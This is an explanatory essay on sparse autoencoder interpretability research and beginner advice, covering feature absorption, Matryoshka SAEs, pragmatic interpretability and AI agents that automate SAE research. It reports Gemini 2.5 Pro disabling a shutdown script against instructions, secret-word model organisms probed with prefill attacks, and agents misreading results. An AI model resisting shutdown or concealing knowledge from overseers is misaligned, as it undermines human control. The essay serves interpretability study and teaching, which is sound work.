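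Deleting words requires knowing which cue to remove, while SHIFT can reveal the cue along the way. This advantage matters little when the cue is gender in a set of biographies, which most people would think to check. Marks wasn't claiming that SAEs are good at spotting such correlations. The deletion result makes him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder problems, but he still thinks the argument behind it holds, because almost no other technique can attempt the task without labels that isolate the cue. Another commenter doubted that the problem would come up much in practice if people put as much effort into creating the missing data as they would into interpretability.

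Later studies have applied similar methods to more complex datasets with promising results, but the deletion post describes their settings as fairly artificial. It suggests testing SHIFT on concepts that don't depend on particular words, such as the difference between a correct answer and a flattering one. Success on such a task, with word deletion and probes as baselines, would be much stronger evidence for SAEs than the professor and nurse test.

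### Fixing known flaws

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an interpretability researcher, thinks that giving up on SAEs is an overcorrection. He calls them the best attempt so far at breaking a model's activity into the concepts it uses, and considers finding those concepts the only way to fully understand how a model thinks. He admits that SAEs didn't help his own research at all, because, he says, he worked on networks small enough to analyse by hand. He also missed the excitement about SAEs in 2024, so he had less reason to be disappointed. His suggestions for better SAEs include using earlier tokens to decide which latents should be active, and repeatedly adding new latents while discarding those that don't help.

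This argument is mostly about what SAEs could become, and it depends on wanting to understand models fully. Smith and colleagues don't know whether models have a single set of "true" concepts to find. But they say it is extremely hard to tell which flaws in SAEs are fundamental and which can be fixed.

Researchers have made progress on feature absorption, a flaw in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate on some examples because a more specific latent already represents the concept there. Suppose an SAE has one latent for punctuation marks and another for commas. Both should be active on a comma. But if the comma latent's direction already includes the punctuation direction, the SAE can reconstruct the activation equally well with the comma latent alone. With a penalty of 2 for each active latent, as in the earlier two-number example, the total penalty is then 2 instead of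 4. Training therefore favours a punctuation latent that is inactive on commas. Anyone who relied on it to detect punctuation would miss every comma, and its description would not mention this exception.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) studied absorption in latents that are supposed to detect a word's first letter, which is easy to check. Absorption was more common in SAEs with more latents and in those that kept fewer latents active at once, so making an SAE larger or sparser can make the problem worse.

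In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train SAEs that contain several nested dictionaries of increasing size. Each dictionary includes the smaller ones and has to reconstruct the activation by itself. If the smallest dictionary has a punctuation latent but no room for a comma latent, the punctuation latent has to be active on commas, or that dictionary's reconstruction gets worse. In artificial data with general and specific concepts, an ordinary SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE avoided it.

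The improvement carries over to a real language model. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Matryoshka SAEs had substantially less absorption than other SAEs on Gemma 2 2B in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. They also ranked at or near the top in sparse probing and in removing misleading cues. But they take more compute to train, and two training runs may still produce different latents. These comparisons were with other SAEs, so they don't show whether Matryoshka SAEs would have beaten the dense probe at detecting harmful intent.

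Smith and colleagues deprioritised SAE research, but in the same post they called Matryoshka SAEs a hopeful sign. They recommended projects that take a known flaw, work out why it happens, try a fix and check that the flaw has shrunk. They also wanted people to look for new flaws, find better ways to measure them, and study what holds SAEs back on downstream tasks. They thought it worthwhile to make SAEs cheaper to train, even if quality drops somewhat, and to get similar results from other methods of grouping activations. They wanted much less work on small improvements in the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

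Their post includes a small project of the recommended kind. Some latents are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens and are often hard to interpret. The usual penalty on the number of active latents doesn't discourage this, because it depends only on how often latents are active on average. The team replaced it with

λ Σ ωᵢ(1 + ωᵢ/ω₀)

where ωᵢ is the fraction of tokens on which latent i is active and ω₀ sets the point at which frequent activity becomes expensive. Under the old penalty, one latent active on half of all tokens costs the same as ten latents active on 5 per cent each. With ω₀ at 0.1, the single latent costs four times as much as the ten together.

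The new penalty largely eliminated the frequent latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse, but the team wasn't sure that this made the SAEs better. One reader suggested that the frequent latents might represent something real, in which case splitting them up would take the SAE further from the model's own concepts. Rajamanoharan later co-wrote a paper called *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, which is listed in Shallow Review's overview of the field, *Sparse Coding*. Removing an apparent flaw may not improve the SAE, so a project like this also has to test whether the flaw is real.

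### What this means for a beginner

These arguments mostly support using existing SAEs to explore a model or a dataset. A newcomer could download an SAE, use it to look for unexpected differences between two models, and give a language model the same task for comparison. They could then test the most interesting finding without relying on the SAE, for example by labelling new examples by hand. Even if the language model did just as well, the newcomer would have learned something about the two models.

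For someone who wants to improve SAEs, absorption is a better subject than another small change to the architecture. A researcher can test a fix for absorption on a task with known right answers, such as identifying a word's first letter. A slightly better reconstruction score from a new architecture may mean very little, and Shallow Review estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers already work on SAEs and related methods.

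## What mentors now tell beginners

Neel Nanda began steering newcomers away from SAEs shortly before his team at Google DeepMind published its negative results. In his February 2025 call for applications to the summer round of MATS, he wrote that he was less excited about SAE projects than in earlier rounds. He would still supervise them, preferably ones that measured or fixed a basic flaw, but he doubted that SAEs would be a complete solution. The other topics he listed included models that write out long chains of thought before answering, and how finetuning changes a model's internals.

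In his next call, that August, he described SAEs as a useful tool, but said people easily waste effort on them when a simpler method would do as well or better. He told applicants to start with the obvious thing. He had also become fairly pessimistic about ambitious interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer a model completely or almost completely.

### Three stages of learning

Nanda gave his fullest advice in a guide for beginners that he updated in September 2025. The first of its three stages is at most a month on the basics. Beginners write a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) from scratch and learn a few core techniques well enough to code them on a small model such as GPT-2 Small. These include using an SAE, linear probes, and activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Beginners don't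 need to train an SAE. Nanda recommends the SAE chapter of ARENA, a set of coding tutorials, mainly for a sense of what SAEs are good and bad at.

Beginners then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. In the last stage, they work in sprints of one or two weeks and switch to something else after each sprint unless it went very well.

The order depends on how quickly people get feedback. Someone who writes an experiment finds out within hours whether the code works. It takes weeks to learn when to abandon a project, and months to learn which ideas are good. Nanda therefore tells beginners to practise the fast skills first and to borrow their ideas from a paper or a mentor. He suggests these starter projects:

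| Starter project | Skills |
|---|---|
| Extend a paper that found a single direction behind a model's refusals | Activation patching, steering vectors |
| Try a recent method for studying chains of thought on new kinds of prompts | Interpreting reasoning models, running models from code |
| Rebuild probes for true and false statements on a newer model and try to break them | Probing, building datasets |
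| Form a hypothesis from Neuronpedia's diagrams of how latents affect each other, then test it another way | Reading the diagrams, prompting, scientific habits |
| Find the secret word in a model trained to hide it | Simple readouts, SAEs, prompting |
| Explore models with emergent misalignment | Steering vectors, SAEs, perhaps finetuning |
| Investigate prompts where a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer | Open-ended exploration |

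SAEs appear in two of the seven, both times alongside other methods. Nanda advises against starting with anything that needs a lot of compute, or with highly technical papers such as *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

### Fads, and what a first project is for

The same guide warns about fads, which Nanda describes as lines of research that are popular for a year or so, make some progress, run into limits and lose the field's attention. Newcomers are at particular risk because they catch up by reading older papers. His examples include interpreting tiny models trained on algorithmic tasks, a subject he had worked on himself.

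He thought the field was at the tail end of another fad, incremental SAE research, which included small refinements of the method, first demonstrations that SAEs can be applied to something, and papers that pick a task and report how SAEs do on it. He had worked on some of these papers too. He thinks they made sense when SAEs might still have transformed the field and each paper taught people something about them, but not anymore.

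He still encouraged substantially different ways of splitting up activations, and fixes for conceptual flaws in SAEs, such as Matryoshka SAEs. He was also happy for people to use SAEs as one tool in a larger investigation or as a baseline, especially when they don't know exactly what they are looking for. He discouraged projects whose only motivation was "what if we used SAEs for X?", unless there was a good argument for them. But he told readers who believed in such a project to go ahead, since he might be wrong.

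Nanda deliberately placed this warning after the stage of throwaway projects, where he doesn't want beginners to worry about novelty. So whether it applies to a first project depends on whether the project is meant to teach the beginner or to add to the field's knowledge. Someone who spends three days trying a Gemma Scope SAE on an arbitrary task has practised running experiments even if the result is dull. The same idea is much riskier for a 12-week fellowship that is supposed to produce a paper, because the paper needs a result that is new to other researchers.

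Learning and contributing aren't fully separate aims. Nanda calls good public work a beginner's best credential, so someone who needs a mentor or a job has a reason to think about novelty fairly early. But the poor results of SAEs on downstream tasks mainly bear on whether SAE projects contribute to the field. They don't show that a beginner learns less from a few days with an SAE than from a few days with a probe.

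### Choosing the problem before the method

In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues described an approach they call pragmatic interpretability. A researcher starts with a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, then finds a proxy task that can be scored on today's models and would show progress on the problem. The researcher chooses a method only after that, starting with the simplest. Google DeepMind recommends spending a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything more elaborate.

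The team had used this approach to study why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem. It sometimes disabled the script that would do this, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's chain of thought and never needed to look at its activations. They found that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

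Pragmatic interpretability can still include work on SAEs. The team is still excited about SAE research tied to a task, such as uncovering a model's hidden goal, but notes that many people already work on this. It thinks a researcher can have a large impact much more easily by studying reasoning models, because fewer people have studied them.

Nanda's current stream at MATS follows the same approach. The MATS page for the Winter 2027 round, *Neel Nanda*, lists problems such as detecting deception, explaining why a model did something concerning, and stopping models from realising they are being tested. Fellows may study a model's internals in depth or simply read and edit its chain of thought, whichever suits the problem.

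### A five-day example

The secret-word project from Nanda's list is a good way to practise this. Suppose a mentor has twelve copies of a small chat model. Each copy hints at a different word but has been finetuned never to say it, and only the mentor has the list of words. A beginner has five days to find the words. They develop their methods on four copies, then make one guess per method for each of the other eight.

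They spend the first day on prompting. They ask each copy for hints and have another language model guess the word. They also try a prefill attack, in which they write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret word is", and let the model continue. Google DeepMind reports that prefill attacks were the best available method for extracting secret knowledge.

On the second day, beginners use the logit lens. A language model finishes by multiplying its last activation by a matrix U, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation h from an earlier layer, so the scores Uh give a rough idea of which tokens h encodes. Beginners average these scores over a hint, ignore any word that appears in the hint, and guess the highest-scoring word left.

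The beginner spends the third and fourth days on the SAE. They record how strongly each latent activates while one copy gives hints, then subtract that latent's average activation in the other copies. This removes latents that are active whenever any copy gives a hint. The beginner then reads the passages that most activate the remaining latents. If the word is "clock", latents for time and for walls may rank highly only because the hints mention time and walls, so the beginner has to look for a latent that the hints' text doesn't explain.

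On the last day, the mentor reveals the words. Say prompting found three of the eight, and the logit lens and the SAE found six each. If the beginner had tried only the SAE, six out of eight would have looked like a success, even though the much simpler logit lens does just as well. The SAE might still be useful if it found the two words that the logit lens missed, but the beginner would need more copies to rule out luck. If the prefill attack had found all eight words on the first day, the beginner could have stopped there or trained a model with a more complicated secret.

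These copies are model organisms, models trained to have a known hidden property to test methods for finding it. Google DeepMind holds research on model organisms, and on very small models such as GPT-2 Small, to a higher standard because the findings may be quirks that don't carry over to the most advanced models. Nanda recommends both kinds of model to beginners in his guide. The two positions are compatible if the beginner's aim is to learn, since a known answer gives them quick feedback even when the result is of little use to anyone else.

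### Objections to pragmatic interpretability

One risk is that success at a proxy task stops meaning progress on the real goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only detects when a model openly writes that it should lie. It could score perfectly on a test and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. The team's answer is to check regularly whether someone could succeed at the task without making progress on the goal, and to change the task if so. In the secret-word project, a beginner might find a prompt that works only because of how the mentor finetuned the copies. Testing the prompt on the eight held-back copies wouldn't reveal this, because the mentor made all the copies the same way.

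A more basic objection is that nobody can predict which research will matter. One commenter on the team's post argued that important science often comes from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have explained in advance how their discoveries would change the world. The commenter worried that safety researchers had stopped trying for that kind of breakthrough. Another reader replied that most progress comes from modest steps, and that many people sincerely believe such steps can greatly reduce the risks from AI.

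The team thinks the objection may be right, and its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven research the field needs. They agree that some researchers should do it, but they expect that too many already do, because researchers find it the most appealing work. They also recommend setting a time limit on exploration, often about two weeks, after which researchers can continue if they consciously decide to.

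This dispute is mostly about how the whole field should divide its effort. It matters less in a beginner's first few weeks, when Nanda himself encourages exploring without a plan. The team also warns that curiosity-driven projects can be harder than focused ones because they depend more on research taste, the judgement about ideas that Nanda says takes longest to develop.

### Other mentors and programmes

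Most of this advice comes from Nanda and people who work with him. Callum McDougall, who wrote the ARENA tutorials, and Arthur Conmy co-wrote the post on pragmatic interpretability. Conmy's own stream at MATS tests interpretability techniques on safety problems and compares them with baselines, according to the *Summer 2026* programme page. Because he co-wrote the post, his agreement with Nanda is weaker evidence than an unconnected mentor's would be.

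Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS fellows. He reported in August 2025 that almost all the fellows in his recent rounds had published at a leading conference, and that five of the eight in his latest round had started with little experience in interpretability. But he selects his fellows carefully. For the following round, he planned to choose about eight from 32 finalists after a two-week research sprint. Because of this selection, we can't tell from the fellows' success which kind of first project works best. A better test would compare similar beginners who started on different kinds of projects.

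Some mentors still aim to explain models thoroughly. The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, took fellows in the same summer round to work on a systematic, theoretical account of how neural networks produce their behaviour. It wanted people with a strong background in mathematics, so this was not a typical route for beginners.

Anthropic, whose researchers did much to popularise SAEs, has moved closer to Nanda's position. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so they are harder to monitor by reading their output. Another is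 the growing need to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour by finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

The two teams differ over how closely a task should guide research. Google DeepMind says Lindsey's team follows its curiosity until it understands some behaviour, and uses objective tasks mainly to check the result. It considers Lindsey's team unusually successful at this but doubts that many readers could safely do the same.

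Recent projects in Anthropic's fellowship programme show what newcomers with mentors now work on. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present the J++ lens, a tool for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The team's earlier J-lens averages Jacobians (matrices that describe how small changes in an activation affect what the model computes later) over many token positions, including some that add a lot of noise. The J++ lens instead groups similar activations, computes a separate matrix for each group, and combines the matrices using learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. In the researchers' tests, it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better than the J-lens did.

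This refines an existing tool, as did many of the SAE papers that Nanda called a fad. But the J-lens is new, so researchers may have more to learn from improving it.

Another fellowship project casts doubt on whether some of this work needs SAEs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons by what activates them and what they add to the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in finetuned models. A companion piece from the project argues that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier research assumed. The belief that neurons are hard to interpret was a large part of the case for SAEs, so a beginner could usefully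 add single neurons to the baselines in an SAE project.

The programme still includes SAE projects. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson reported on a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE, in *Circuits Updates*.

### AI agents that improve SAEs

Small improvements to SAEs have also become easier to automate. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes a MATS project in which a researcher left Claude Opus 4.6 running overnight on a benchmark with about 16,000 known features. SAEs were scored by F1, which is high when a latent is active whenever its feature is present and inactive otherwise. The best earlier SAE had scored 0.88. Claude reached 0.95 by morning and 0.97 within another day, with occasional suggestions from the researcher. The final score matched that of a logistic regression probe.

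One of the improvements came from a 2010 paper that the researcher had never heard of. Claude added a second pass that takes whatever the first reconstruction missed, runs it through the encoder, and uses the result to correct the original scores:

new scores = old scores + 0.3 × E(x − x̂)

The SAE then reselects its active latents using the new scores. Bussmann, who helped develop Matryoshka SAEs, replied that his own Claude agents had already reached 0.989 on the same benchmark with a different method.

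The researcher couldn't confirm that the improvements carry over to real language models, where the second pass seemed to break at its original strength. Properly testing a single change on real models can cost more than $1,000 because the scores are noisy and each version needs several training runs. A reader warned that an agent that tries many ideas against one score will keep some that scored well only by luck, and the researcher agreed that this had probably happened.

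By October 2026, agents were working on a harder version of the task. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) instructs them to improve SAEs on real activations from two families of language models without damaging the models' behaviour. Their main goal is a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, the kind of work Smith and colleagues wanted the field to do much less of. A beginner who spends weeks on this by hand is competing with agents that can test ideas day and night.

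Agents are less reliable when they use SAEs to study a model. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) tested ten agents on finding the best latent for each of 20 concepts among the 131,072 latents in a Gemma Scope SAE. The agents wrote their own test sentences and compared candidates. The best agent scored 92.91 at picking latents that distinguish a concept from similar ones, close to the 98.92 for latents chosen by experts. But the best agent scored only 31.47 at finding latents that made the model write about the concept, compared with 57.75 for the experts' choices.

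Tan and colleagues found that the agents often misread their own measurements. The MATS researcher had seen something similar when Claude confidently rejected an idea that a bug had kept it from testing. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but a beginner who hands experiments to an agent still needs to know how to check its work. Short projects with known answers are a good way to learn that.
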